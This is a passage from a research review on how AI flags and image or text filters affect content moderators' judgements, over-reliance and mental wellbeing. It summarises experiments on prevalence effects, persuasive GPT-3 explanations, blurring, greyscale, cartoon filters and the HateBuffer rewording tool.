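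The yellow flag may also do harm that revert rates don't measure. Many of the edits it marks come from well-meaning newcomers, and earlier research found that newcomers often leave after someone undoes their work. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also question whether a sharp threshold is fair, since an edit just above it gets far more scrutiny than an almost identical one just below. They point to Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which sorts edits by how likely they are to be damaging and encourages people to start at the top, so attention declines gradually with the score.

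### When the machine gives a wrong reason

Wikipedia's dots show only a level of suspicion, whereas language models can also generate an argument for their verdict. A fluent argument may persuade people even when the verdict is wrong. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*.

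The researchers chose 100 tweets that three people had already labelled. All three had agreed on half of the tweets and split two to one on the rest. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, then explained why each tweet was hateful and why it was not, so at least one explanation for each tweet supported the wrong label. Some explanations were short, and others were step-by-step arguments. Three new people rated each tweet's hatefulness from 1 to 5 after seeing one explanation, both or none.

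| What the raters saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short argument that it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is not | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |

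Short arguments for the wrong label moved ratings by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Step-by-step arguments for the wrong label had no significant effect, perhaps because GPT-3 needed more convoluted reasoning to defend it. Even neutral descriptions of their context made non-hateful tweets seem less hateful.

Wang and colleagues also compared majority verdicts with and without explanations, and report that explanations could lead people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure probably overstates the effect, because it counts every tweet on which the two groups' verdicts differed. The groups were made up of different people, with only three ratings per tweet, so some verdicts would have differed by chance, especially on tweets that had divided the original annotators. The shifts in average ratings are stronger evidence that explanations influenced people's judgements.

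Showing both arguments left average ratings almost unchanged, but many individual verdicts changed when people saw the two short arguments. The step-by-step pair did better, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with it didn't scroll to the end. Verdicts changed less often once the researchers excluded those 69. A moderator with about 20 seconds per post doesn't have time to read 173 words, let alone compare the arguments.

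Snapchat's professional moderators, by contrast, were no less accurate when the explanations were wrong. One reason may be that the explanations they saw were easier to check, because a moderator can see at a glance whether a tagged word names the target of an insult. GPT-3's explanations often made claims about what the writer meant, which readers can't check without doing the whole task.

Earlier research supports this explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in code, summarises experiments on how people use automated advice. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't mention. A moderator who removes a joke because of a wrong flag makes an error of commission. One who skims an unflagged stretch of video and misses a threat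 makes an error of omission. An experiment that tests only wrong flags won't detect errors of omission. The machine's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the task alone.

### Effort, and deciding before the flag appears

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI.

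The moderators in India who deleted whatever words the software had highlighted may not have trusted the highlights at all. They had a quota to meet, and accepting the highlights was the fastest way to finish. Training them to be more sceptical would do little if disagreeing still took longer. A tool that made it equally quick to accept or reject a flag would remove one reason for following wrong ones.

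Another remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance in experiments, though none of them involved moderators. The method would suit short posts better than long videos, because a flag that appears only after the first decision can't help the reviewer find the relevant moment. A platform could show the location of a possible violation from the start and hold back the score and suggested verdict until the reviewer has decided.

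Hiding the AI's score from moderators when the AI is unsure may reduce their accuracy only slightly. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, showing people the score in such cases barely improved accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that hiding scores reduces over-reliance among moderators.

Advice can also change how people weigh the rest of the evidence. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half saw suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, though the researchers had written them from crowd moderators' verdicts and reasons. The researchers also added details to some disputes, such as a threat, an offer of compensation or a reference to a platform rule, to see which swayed people.

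Without suggestions, five kinds of detail shifted people's judgements towards the business, sometimes even when the customer used them. With suggestions, threats had less effect and technical language had no significant effect. But references to rules had about twice as much effect, and links to an outside authority, which had no significant effect without suggestions, shifted judgements towards the business. One participant trusted the links more "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified them.

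The reasons attached to a suggestion also mattered. Reasons against one side moved people towards the customer, while reasons in favour of a side had no significant effect. Each group had only 25 people, so the changes in individual biases are uncertain. The participant's comment still illustrates a risk for moderation, where a reviewer may assume that the machine has checked facts, such as whether a quotation is real, when it has only classified the text.

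### When violations become rarer or more common

A flag also affects judgement by changing what else is in the queue. Filtering usually raises the share of posts that break a rule, as in the invented queue. Psychologists have found two opposing effects of such changes.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. It appears when people search baggage scans for weapons or medical images for disease. Rarity can also lead people to broaden a category. In prevalence-induced concept change, as examples of a category become rarer, people start to include things they would previously have left out.

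*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments that demonstrated this second effect. In the first, 21 people saw 1,000 dots between purple and blue and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. This shift happened even when researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent and paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

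Two of the experiments were closer to moderation. In one, people judged 800 faces, and as threatening faces became rarer, they began to see neutral ones as threatening. In the other, people reviewed 240 research proposals, and as unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of a reviewer's performance, helps to compare the two effects. If *H* is the share of violations that the reviewer catches and *F* the share of harmless posts that they wrongly remove, then

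*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The first number measures how well the reviewer can tell violations from harmless posts, and the second how reluctant they are to remove anything. A reviewer who catches 84% of violations and wrongly removes 16% of harmless posts has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of about 0. One who catches 50% and wrongly removes 2% has about the same *d′*, but a *c* of about 1. The second reviewer can distinguish posts just as well but needs more convincing before removing one.

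*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that both effects are mainly changes in *c*. The researchers repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed results from 51 people. People became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and less reluctant when they got no feedback. In both cases *d′* stayed about the same.

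Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment, with shapes, gave similar results, except that the category didn't widen when people had received feedback in an earlier round. They seem to have kept the cautious standard they had learned.

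If moderators behave the same way, the effect of a filter depends on feedback. Without feedback, a queue with more violations should make borderline posts look mild, so moderators would leave more of them up. With feedback on every decision, the same queue should make moderators more likely to remove borderline posts. Many moderators probably get feedback on only some decisions, since an employer may check just a sample. A filter also changes how difficult the posts are to judge, which makes the outcome even harder to predict.

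No published experiment appears to have tested either effect on content moderators. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) is the closest test with professionals. In its first experiment, 24 people with at least a year's experience of checking IDs and 54 people without it compared 100 pairs of photographs. Both groups were more likely to accept a fake ID when only 10% were fake than when half were. The professionals did no better, and neither training nor type of job made a difference. With only 24 professionals, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of experience, but the professionals were clearly still affected.

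Professional moderators also share some of the biases that psychologists find in the public. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators judged headlines they had seen before to be more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true, and that prompts to consider accuracy protected them from this effect. Although this is a different bias, the finding makes it less likely that professional experience alone would prevent the effects of prevalence.

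The low-prevalence effect could be most damaging when a platform checks posts that its filter let through. In the invented example, only 0.3% of the posts published without review broke the rules, so moderators auditing a random sample would see almost nothing but harmless posts. If they missed half of the violations, the platform would conclude that its filter had let through half as many as it really had.

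### Test items and extra reviewers

Adding more reviewers may not solve this problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven people missed even more.

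A majority vote makes things worse whenever most people are wrong. If each reviewer independently recognises a violation with probability *p*, the chance that at least two out of three do so is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Three reviewers who each catch 30% of violations would catch only 22% by majority vote. If the platform instead sent a post to an expert whenever any of the three objected, 66% of violations would reach the expert, along with many more harmless posts.

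These students received no feedback during the main task, so they should have widened the category if Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right. Instead, they missed more cancerous cells. However, they had practised with feedback, and the researchers told them how common cancerous cells were in each block. Knowing that targets are rare may be enough to make people cautious about reporting them, which matters for auditors who know they are checking posts the filter classified as safe.

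Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Such platforms mix in test items with known answers to score people and give them feedback. In the experiment, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. Some people got test items with the same share of cancerous cells, while others got test items that were half cancerous. The second group missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images.

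Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. People systematically underestimated the probability of the rare cases, so the researchers used the test items to correct their estimates. This further improved the labels and the models trained on them.

A moderation platform could try the same approach by adding known violations to its audit samples. It hasn't been tested on hate speech or violent video, where the right answer is often less clear than for a blood cell. It would also expose auditors to more violations. For graphic violence, a platform would have to weigh better detection against the harm of showing people footage that someone has already reviewed, but for spam or scams that harm would be negligible.

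### Flags that express an employer's priorities

Moderators may also follow a flag because they know what their employer wants. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance*, observed work at three very large Chinese platforms and interviewed staff. Moderators there have to satisfy both the government and the company. The government puts social and political security first and can punish a platform for what it leaves up. The company also wants to keep posts that bring in traffic and revenue.

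The platforms deal with this by deliberately making their algorithms too strict. The first screening satisfies the government's requirements, and moderators then review the flagged posts more flexibly, with the company's commercial interests in mind. A flag in this system is closer to a warning that the authorities might object than to a prediction that a careful moderator would remove the post. Moderators who understood this would expect many flags to be wrong and have good reason to overrule them.

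Zhao and Zhang consider working with the algorithms largely beneficial. They say it helped moderators who favoured one set of demands understand the other, and brought people with different values closer to a common approach. They also conclude that it made decisions more accurate, but accuracy here partly means satisfying both the state and the company, so removing a harmless post could count as correct. Observation and interviews also can't show how often moderators overrule a flag, or how often they are right to do so.

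The fieldwork shows why a moderator's agreement with a flag is hard to interpret. A moderator who removes a doubtful post after a flag may trust the machine, may have found the violation because of the flag, or may be avoiding blame. The record of the decision is the same in each case. If a platform punishes missed violations more than wrong removals, even a moderator who thinks the flag is probably wrong has a reason to follow it.

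At the Chinese platforms, moderators' corrections also lead to changes in the algorithms and the written guidelines. This can improve both, but only if moderators correct the machine. If they accept its mistakes, the next version is trained to treat them as correct. Gutiérrez and colleagues call a gradual shift in people's labels towards a model's output "semantic drift", and warn that it can make annotators agree more while their labels become less valid. A platform that monitored only agreement would mistake this drift for an improvement. To detect it, the platform would need to have people label some posts without seeing the flags, then compare those labels with the ones from its normal queue.

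## Exposure: flags that blur, grey out or reword content

Software can also use a flag to blur a picture, remove its colour, redraw it as a sketch or swap an insult for a milder phrase before a moderator sees the post. The queue stays just as long, so this can help only by making each post less disturbing.

### From a flag to a softer display

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design, in which one model identifies disturbing pictures and a second alters them. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a system for ordinary social media users that alters only the parts of a post that match a user's sensitivities. In pictures, it can blur those parts, cover them with a dark rectangle, erase them and fill in the background, or replace them with something harmless. It can also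 repaint the picture in a style such as Cubism. In text, it can blur single words or rewrite the passage.

An ordinary user can leave a picture blurred and scroll on. A moderator has to decide whether it breaks a rule and may need the original for that. The share of disturbing pictures that a moderator still sees in full is

*S* = 1 − *r* × (1 − *u*),

where *r* is the share of disturbing pictures that the classifier flags and *u* the share of those that the moderator has to uncover. In the invented example from the workload section, each of the 25 moderators saw 72 violating posts a day. Suppose these are all disturbing pictures, the classifier flags 90% of them and the moderator uncovers 40% of the blurred ones. *S* is then 46%, so the moderator sees 33 of the 72 in full. If the moderator has to uncover 90%, the number rises to about 66, and the blur does little more than give a moment's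 warning.

Most experiments used no classifier and altered every item, including the harmless ones, so they tested the effects of the altered display but not of flagging. In a real system, only suspicious pictures would be blurred, so the blur would also be a hint that a picture is harmful and could lead a reviewer to remove a harmless one.

### Measuring mood, anxiety and intrusive memories

The most common measure in these experiments is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). People rate how strongly they feel each of 20 emotions on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten are negative, such as "distressed", "upset" and "afraid", and ten are positive, such as "interested", "alert" and "determined". The ratings in each set add up to a total between 10 and 50, and one total can change without the other. A higher positive total may therefore mean that people found the task more engaging, not that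 it upset them less.

State anxiety is how anxious someone feels at a given moment, as opposed to how anxious they tend to be. A questionnaire measures it with six statements such as "I feel tense", each rated from 1 to 4.

Intrusive memories, or intrusions, come to mind without any effort to recall them. They are a common symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder and can make its other symptoms worse. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) had people look at disturbing pictures and then read neutral science articles for five minutes. Participants pressed a key each time one of the pictures came to mind, and afterwards rated how vivid, unwanted and distressing these memories were. Of the three measures, intrusive memories come closest to the harm that moderators describe, although memories in the first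 few minutes may not predict those that last for months.

### How much of a picture a reviewer needs

Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an image a reviewer can see and still correctly identify it as objectionable. They collected 785 sexual, violent and safe images, about half of them photographs and half synthetic, such as cartoons. They built a tool that showed the images in six ways and published their plan before running the main experiment.

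Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, carried it out with crowdworkers and 180 of the images. Each person judged nine pictures, three of each kind, in one of the six displays:

- no blur
- a medium blur that people could not change
- a strong blur that people could not change
- a strong blur with a slider that made it weaker or stronger
- a strong blur that cleared permanently in small areas where people clicked
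- a strong blur that cleared in a small area for as long as the mouse hovered over it

| Display | Accuracy, compared with no blur | Agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by this work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 points | 18% |

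A fixed blur made people less accurate, and a stronger blur reduced accuracy further. When people could uncover what they needed, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group without blur. Completion times did not differ significantly between the displays, even though the group that uncovered content by clicking had to click far more than the others.

The emotional results were weaker. People who hovered expected to feel significantly less exhausted than those who saw unblurred pictures, and people with the slider reported a significantly more positive mood. But no display significantly changed negative mood, comfort or the balance of good and bad experiences. To answer the exhaustion questions, people had to imagine doing this work as a job, though they had judged only nine pictures. The percentages in the table fit groups of about 30 to 38 people, so a few different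 answers would have changed them noticeably.

Control over the blur seems to matter, but using it can also be tiresome. More people expected to feel drained when they had to click on a blurred picture than when they saw it without blur. Das and colleagues suggest that the amount of clicking may explain this. They recommend the hover design, which preserved accuracy and had the lowest exhaustion scores. They logged clicks and mouse movements but do not report how much of each picture people uncovered, so it's unclear how much less people saw with the hover design.

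### Two weeks with greyscale or blur at Google

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan ran a more realistic test in 2019, with professional moderators working through Google's live review queues. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, the moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then 76 of them saw images in greyscale and 37 saw them blurred for another two weeks. All of them filled in the PANAS after each two-week period.

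Moderators' positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur. Their negative mood did not change significantly with either. They commented that greyscale softened the emotional impact of the images and that the blur was frustrating to work with.

Later papers describe the blur study in conflicting ways. Park and colleagues cite it as showing that greyscale and blur together led to more positive emotional responses. Lewitzka and colleagues write in one passage that blurring raised positive mood, but everywhere else they report that it lowered it. Das and colleagues say that Google's moderators could hover over a blurred image to see the original, but later in the same paper they call the blur fixed and non-interactive.

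This last discrepancy affects how we should read the crowdworker experiment, because if Google's moderators could hover, then in the only test of such a tool on professionals, it made their mood less positive. Google's tool seems to have restored the whole image, while the crowdworkers uncovered one small area at a time. The number of images may matter more than this difference. Hovering over nine pictures is a minor chore, but a moderator who sees hundreds a day would have to do it hundreds of times.

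Das and colleagues report that moderators still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively in greyscale, and they cite the study as further evidence that blur makes decisions less accurate. Park and colleagues, however, cite the same study for the claim that neither greyscale nor blur harmed performance.

One weakness is that every moderator saw ordinary images in the first fortnight and altered images in the second. A quieter news week or the novelty of the new display could therefore have changed their mood. Moderators could also compare the two displays, and may have expected the altered images to be easier on them. Neither problem easily explains why greyscale and blur had opposite effects on positive mood, unless the two groups worked at different times or on different material.

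### Two larger experiments without a benefit

Lewitzka and colleagues ran two experiments with American crowdworkers. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results. Participants learned rules based on Facebook's and then judged 32 pictures. Twenty-four were disturbing, showing content such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Five were ambiguous and three were neutral.

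In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see all the pictures unaltered, in greyscale or blurred. They had adjusted the blur in pilot tests so that people could still tell what each picture showed.

Looking at the pictures made people more anxious and worsened their mood, by about the same amount in all three groups. Depending on the measure of mood or anxiety, the data were about 17 to 25 times as likely if the display had no effect as if it had one. For the number of intrusions, the ratio was about 10. These ratios, called Bayes factors, depend on the size of effect expected in advance, for which the researchers used a standard default.

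The blur group had more intrusions than the group with unaltered pictures. In one analysis, the estimate was 42% more, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% fewer to 112% more. This is compatible with no difference, but it makes a large benefit from blurring unlikely.

The second experiment gave participants the option Facebook's moderators have to blur or grey out images. Before starting, 365 people picked one format for the whole task. Unaltered images were chosen by 70%, greyscale by 16% and blur by 14%. About half of those who chose unaltered images said they wanted to make accurate decisions.

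Again, people who chose an altered format did no better on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusions than people who saw unaltered pictures. They averaged 8.8 intrusions during the five minutes of reading, compared with 9.2 in the unaltered group, and rated their intrusions as more distressing. Yet 68% of the greyscale group and 51% of the blur group said the format had made the pictures less upsetting, so a platform that only asked its moderators whether the tool helped would have concluded that it did.

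Because people chose their own format, the second experiment can't measure the format's effect. Those who chose blur or greyscale may have been more sensitive than the others. If so, the altered pictures might have helped them, and they might have felt worse than the others if they had seen the unaltered ones. The first experiment is better evidence because it assigned formats at random.

Accuracy hardly differed between formats. In the first experiment, participants judged an average of 13.6 of the 14 clearest rule-breaking pictures correctly when the pictures were unaltered, 13.5 when they were blurred and 13.4 when they were in greyscale. This is a weak test because the pictures were easy and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong, which would have removed many of the people confused by the blur. The researchers do not report how long decisions took, and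 participants faced none of the time pressure of a real queue.

### Do viewers imagine what they can't see?

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people fill in the missing parts of an altered picture. They may mistake a blurred figure sleeping on the ground for a corpse, or a dark puddle in a black-and-white picture for blood. The imagined scene could be as upsetting as the original picture, or worse, and the effort of imagining it could make it easier to remember.

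Participants reported imagining what the filters hid. On a scale from 1 to 4, the blur group in the first experiment rated their effort to imagine hidden details at 3.8, and the greyscale group rated their effort to imagine colours at 2.8. In the second experiment, 12% of those who chose blur mentioned without prompting that it made them imagine the details. A participant in Sarridis and colleagues' study of image filters similarly complained that some filters "make you imagine whatever you want".

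This doesn't show that imagination cancelled out a benefit, because the researchers asked one group about details and the other about colours, and had no comparable question for people who saw unaltered pictures. After the second experiment, people who had seen altered pictures also described them as less clear and vivid in their minds than people who had seen the unaltered ones did. If imagination had fully restored the pictures, that difference should have disappeared.

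A simpler explanation is that people react to what a picture means. The researchers chose a blur that left every picture recognisable, because a moderator has to recognise a picture to judge it. If the distress comes from knowing that the picture shows a murdered person, any display clear enough to judge will also cause distress. Hiding fine detail would then help only when the detail is the worst part, as it might be in a close-up of a wound.

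Blurring seems to weaken the body's first reaction. Skin conducts electricity slightly better when a person is emotionally aroused, and *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement* (2010) reports that blurring arousing pictures reduced this response. Shrinking them reduced it more. Blurring could weaken the reaction in the first seconds without changing a person's mood fifteen minutes later. Shrinking may be a simple alternative that keeps pictures sharp, but the moderation experiments described here did not test it.

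Blurring flagged content could have a further drawback, because the blur signals that something bad may be underneath. Lewitzka and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Instagram by Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, which found that its sensitive-content screens made people anxious beforehand but did not soften their reactions to the negative content.

### Why the experiments disagree

The papers disagree less than their titles and abstracts suggest. The Google test, the six-display experiment and both of Lewitzka and colleagues' experiments measured negative mood, and none found that blur or greyscale significantly reduced it. The improvements were in positive mood and expected exhaustion.

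Part of the remaining difference may come from how much control people had. Das and colleagues quote Chris Harrison, a psychologist on Facebook's resiliency team, who argued that simply having such settings helps because they give moderators control over what they see. People with a slider could adjust each picture, whereas Lewitzka and colleagues' participants either had no choice or made one choice for all 32 pictures, which may not have felt like control. Their results therefore count against a fixed blur and a fixed greyscale but offer little evidence about a tool that people can adjust for each image.

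Only about 6% of Lewitzka and colleagues' crowdworkers had any experience of moderation, and some of those may have handled only spam or text. Experienced moderators may have grown numb to pictures like those in the study or become more sensitive to them, and either could change how a blur affects them. Professionals also lose more when a tool slows them down or causes mistakes, because their employers measure speed and accuracy. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, some professionals have told researchers that these tools make it harder to work accurately.

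A session with 32 pictures could be too short to show a small benefit that builds up over thousands of pictures, or a cumulative harm such as eye strain or irritation. Google's test lasted long enough to detect some of these effects, but it had few people in the blur group and did not measure intrusions.

A better experiment would randomly assign professional moderators to an adjustable display or an ordinary one for several weeks, and have them record intrusive memories at home. It would also need to log how much of each picture they uncovered, because otherwise a null result could mean either that the display doesn't help or that moderators switched it off.

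### Turning photographs into drawings

Newer filters are meant to remove what is upsetting about a picture while keeping its information. In style transfer, a neural network redraws a photograph in the style of another image. Sarridis and colleagues used it to turn photographs into black-and-white drawings, lightly coloured drawings and paintings, and compared these with a full blur and a blur that covered only the disturbing area.

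The study's 107 participants were mostly journalists, human rights investigators and others who look at violent images for work, and 57% saw such material at least several times a week. Few if any were content moderators. In the first part, the study paired each filter with one picture. Participants rated seven negative feelings after seeing the filtered version, described what they thought it showed, and rated the same feelings for the original. In the second part, they rated how disturbing four other pictures were with each of the five filters.

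| Filter | Drop in negative feelings (one picture per filter) | Could describe the picture | Disturbance, 1–5 (same four pictures) | Would use it at work, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 30% | 97% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Coloured drawing | 18% | 82% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Painting | 38% | 81% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Partial blur | 26% | 96% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Full blur | 26% | 7% | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The black-and-white drawing was the best overall, because nearly everyone could describe the picture and, in the second part, it was the least disturbing of the five versions. The first two columns are a poor basis for ranking the filters because each filter altered a different picture. The original behind the coloured drawing, for example, was much milder than the rest, so there was less distress to remove. The second part is a fairer comparison because every filter altered the same four pictures.

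All participants saw both filtered and original versions, so they could guess which ones the researchers expected to be less upsetting. Lewitzka and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study by Besançon and colleagues, in which artistic filters made pictures of surgery seem less repulsive. Lewitzka and colleagues showed each of their own participants only one format and found no benefit. However, they did not test a drawing filter, so drawings may still work better than blur or greyscale.

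Describing a picture is also easier than applying a policy to it. A drawing may show a man lying on the floor but not whether he is bleeding, and a rule on graphic violence may depend on that. Sarridis and colleagues did not test how well people applied rules or measure their speed.

The professionals said they would most readily use the partial blur, even though they rated it the most disturbing, because it kept most of the picture intact and they needed that for their work. The crowdworkers who turned down blur to stay accurate had made a similar choice. A display that hides too much may therefore protect few people, because those with a choice will not use it.

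Participants suggested using a filter only at particular moments. They could look at the drawing first to prepare for the original, sort a large batch of pictures as drawings and open only those that needed closer study, or use the filter when returning to a picture they had already examined. The second idea looks the most promising for moderators. If drawings are enough to settle the clear cases, moderators never have to see those originals, whereas with the first idea they would still see them.

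### Cartoon car crashes

Video adds movement and sound, and moderators often have to pause or replay it. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, tested several ways of making it easier to watch. They showed ten clips of car crashes, each 10 to 15 seconds long, to 280 crowdworkers in seven groups of 40. One group saw the clips unaltered, another saw them blurred, a third saw them in greyscale and a fourth saw them redrawn frame by frame as a cartoon. Everyone answered questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars in each clip.

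| Display | Correct answers out of 30 | Negative emotions that rose significantly, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.38 | 6 |
| Greyscale | 21.08 | 6 |
| Blur | 18.00 | 5 |
| Cartoon | 13.15 | 0 |

Of these four groups, only the cartoon group had no significant rise in any negative emotion. It also gave 41% fewer correct answers than the group with unaltered clips. Both results may have occurred because people could hardly see the crash, so they were less upset by it and less able to tell how many cars were involved.

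The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears from the last column. Lee and colleagues tested each emotion separately within each group, and these counts use the ordinary 5% threshold. An emotion can rise significantly in one group and not in another even when the two changes are nearly the same. Comparing the changes between groups directly would have been more convincing.

A small follow-up found no loss of accuracy. Nine people, three per condition, watched 20 clips a day for three days. Those who saw cartoon versions answered an average of 45.7 out of 60 questions correctly, compared with 44.7 for those who saw unaltered clips. The researchers suggest that the anonymous crowdworkers had rushed, while people in the supervised study concentrated. Groups of three are too small to show whether the filter affects accuracy. If rushing does explain the difference, the filter would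 reduce accuracy most when moderators work under a tight quota.

For ethical reasons, the clips showed only collisions between cars, without injured people, and several participants in the smaller studies said that such clips were too ordinary to upset them much. One person found a clip frightening because the sound remained when the screen changed, and suggested filtering out screams and crying babies. Muting may reduce accuracy only slightly where the violation is visible, but a moderator checking for threats has to hear what people say.

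### Rewording hate speech

Text does harm through its meaning rather than through colours or edges that could be softened, so HateBuffer, a tool built by Park and colleagues, hides or changes words. They tested its parts separately by dividing 80 people in South Korea into four groups of 20. Everyone acted as a moderator for a fictional news site and judged the same 100 Korean comments, half of them hateful.

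Before the experiment, GPT-4o wrote ten milder versions of each comment. A second model discarded versions whose meaning differed too much from the original, and the researchers picked the best three. The process used offensive passages that human annotators had already marked. The harmless comments also had marked words, so that the marks would not reveal which comments were harmless.

| What people saw | Severity of hateful comments, 1–5 | Mood balance, before and after | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes for 100 comments |
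|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text with key words marked | 3.94 | 12.0, then 2.0 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Targets covered | 3.56 | 10.7, then 2.7 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Insults reworded | 3.66 | 10.4, then 0.2 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on click | 3.58 | 10.4, then −0.3 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

The mood balance is positive feelings minus negative ones and can range from −24 to 24. It fell sharply in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly afterwards. The same was true of fatigue.

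People who saw reworded insults caught slightly more of the hateful comments, but the differences in recall could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.173). The differences in speed were clearer, and people using the full version of HateBuffer took 39% longer than those who saw the original text. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 comments a day would take an extra 71 minutes.

Park and colleagues think that the extra time may explain why nobody felt better. Each comment was milder, but people spent longer thinking about it. They also had to work out what the original probably said, which is tiring. This resembles the imagination hypothesis for pictures. One participant reported often deleting comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario". Guesses like this could raise recall but also lead to wrong removals.

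Another possibility is that the session was too short for a benefit to appear. In interviews, participants described an effect that the mood scales don't measure. One person who read the original comments began to wonder whether the baseball players under attack had done something wrong. People who saw altered comments felt less likely to absorb the prejudices in them. One said that hiding the target would help most when the abuse was aimed at a group the reader belongs to. These impressions come from a single session, but a moderator who reads hate speech every day for years might value such a benefit even if each shift felt just as tiring.

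Covering the target can also hide the violation. Sometimes the word for the group is a slur, and without it the comment may look like ordinary criticism. After seeing the originals in their interviews, some participants wanted to delete comments they had left up. Participants with the full version could avoid this by clicking to see the original. One checked everything because making the judgement was his job, while another looked at only two of the original insults, to spare himself.

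The tool would probably perform worse with a live classifier. Insults the classifier missed would appear in full, and harmless phrases it flagged by mistake would be reworded oddly, which would slow moderators down. New slang and coded insults would be the hardest for it to catch, and these are also what human moderators are most useful for catching.

Rewording also complicates appeals. A user who challenges a removal will defend the words they wrote, but the moderator may have judged the reworded version. Platforms could show the original to whoever reviews the appeal, or require the first moderator to read it before removing the comment. The second option would be fairer to users, but moderators would have to read the original of every comment they removed, and those are the comments the tool is meant to protect them from.

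## Wellbeing: whether less exposure means less harm

Moderators still have to review every post when posts are blurred or reworded. A filter can keep some disturbing posts from reaching them, but how much that helps depends on how distress grows with the amount of material. If each violent post does the same small amount of harm, halving the number of posts halves the harm. If the harm comes mainly from seeing such posts day after day, cutting them from 50 a day to 18 may change little. Quotas, low pay and insecure contracts can also cause distress, and a filter may leave these unchanged or make them worse.

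### How distressed moderators are

Three recent surveys used the CORE-10 questionnaire. People rate from 0 to 4 each of ten statements about anxiety, depression, trauma and everyday functioning over the past week. Totals up to 10 count as non-clinical, and totals of 25 or more count as severe.

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) repeated the survey at a company that moderates for the entertainment industry, where about 80% of the moderators answered. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali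 and colleagues, 2025) used separate questionnaires for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression.

| Survey | Moderators | Share above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188, the largest group in Europe | 34.6% with moderate or worse distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 at one company, mostly in Asia | 24.4% with moderate or worse distress |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 in Africa, 62% of them former moderators | 55% with distress scores above 20 |
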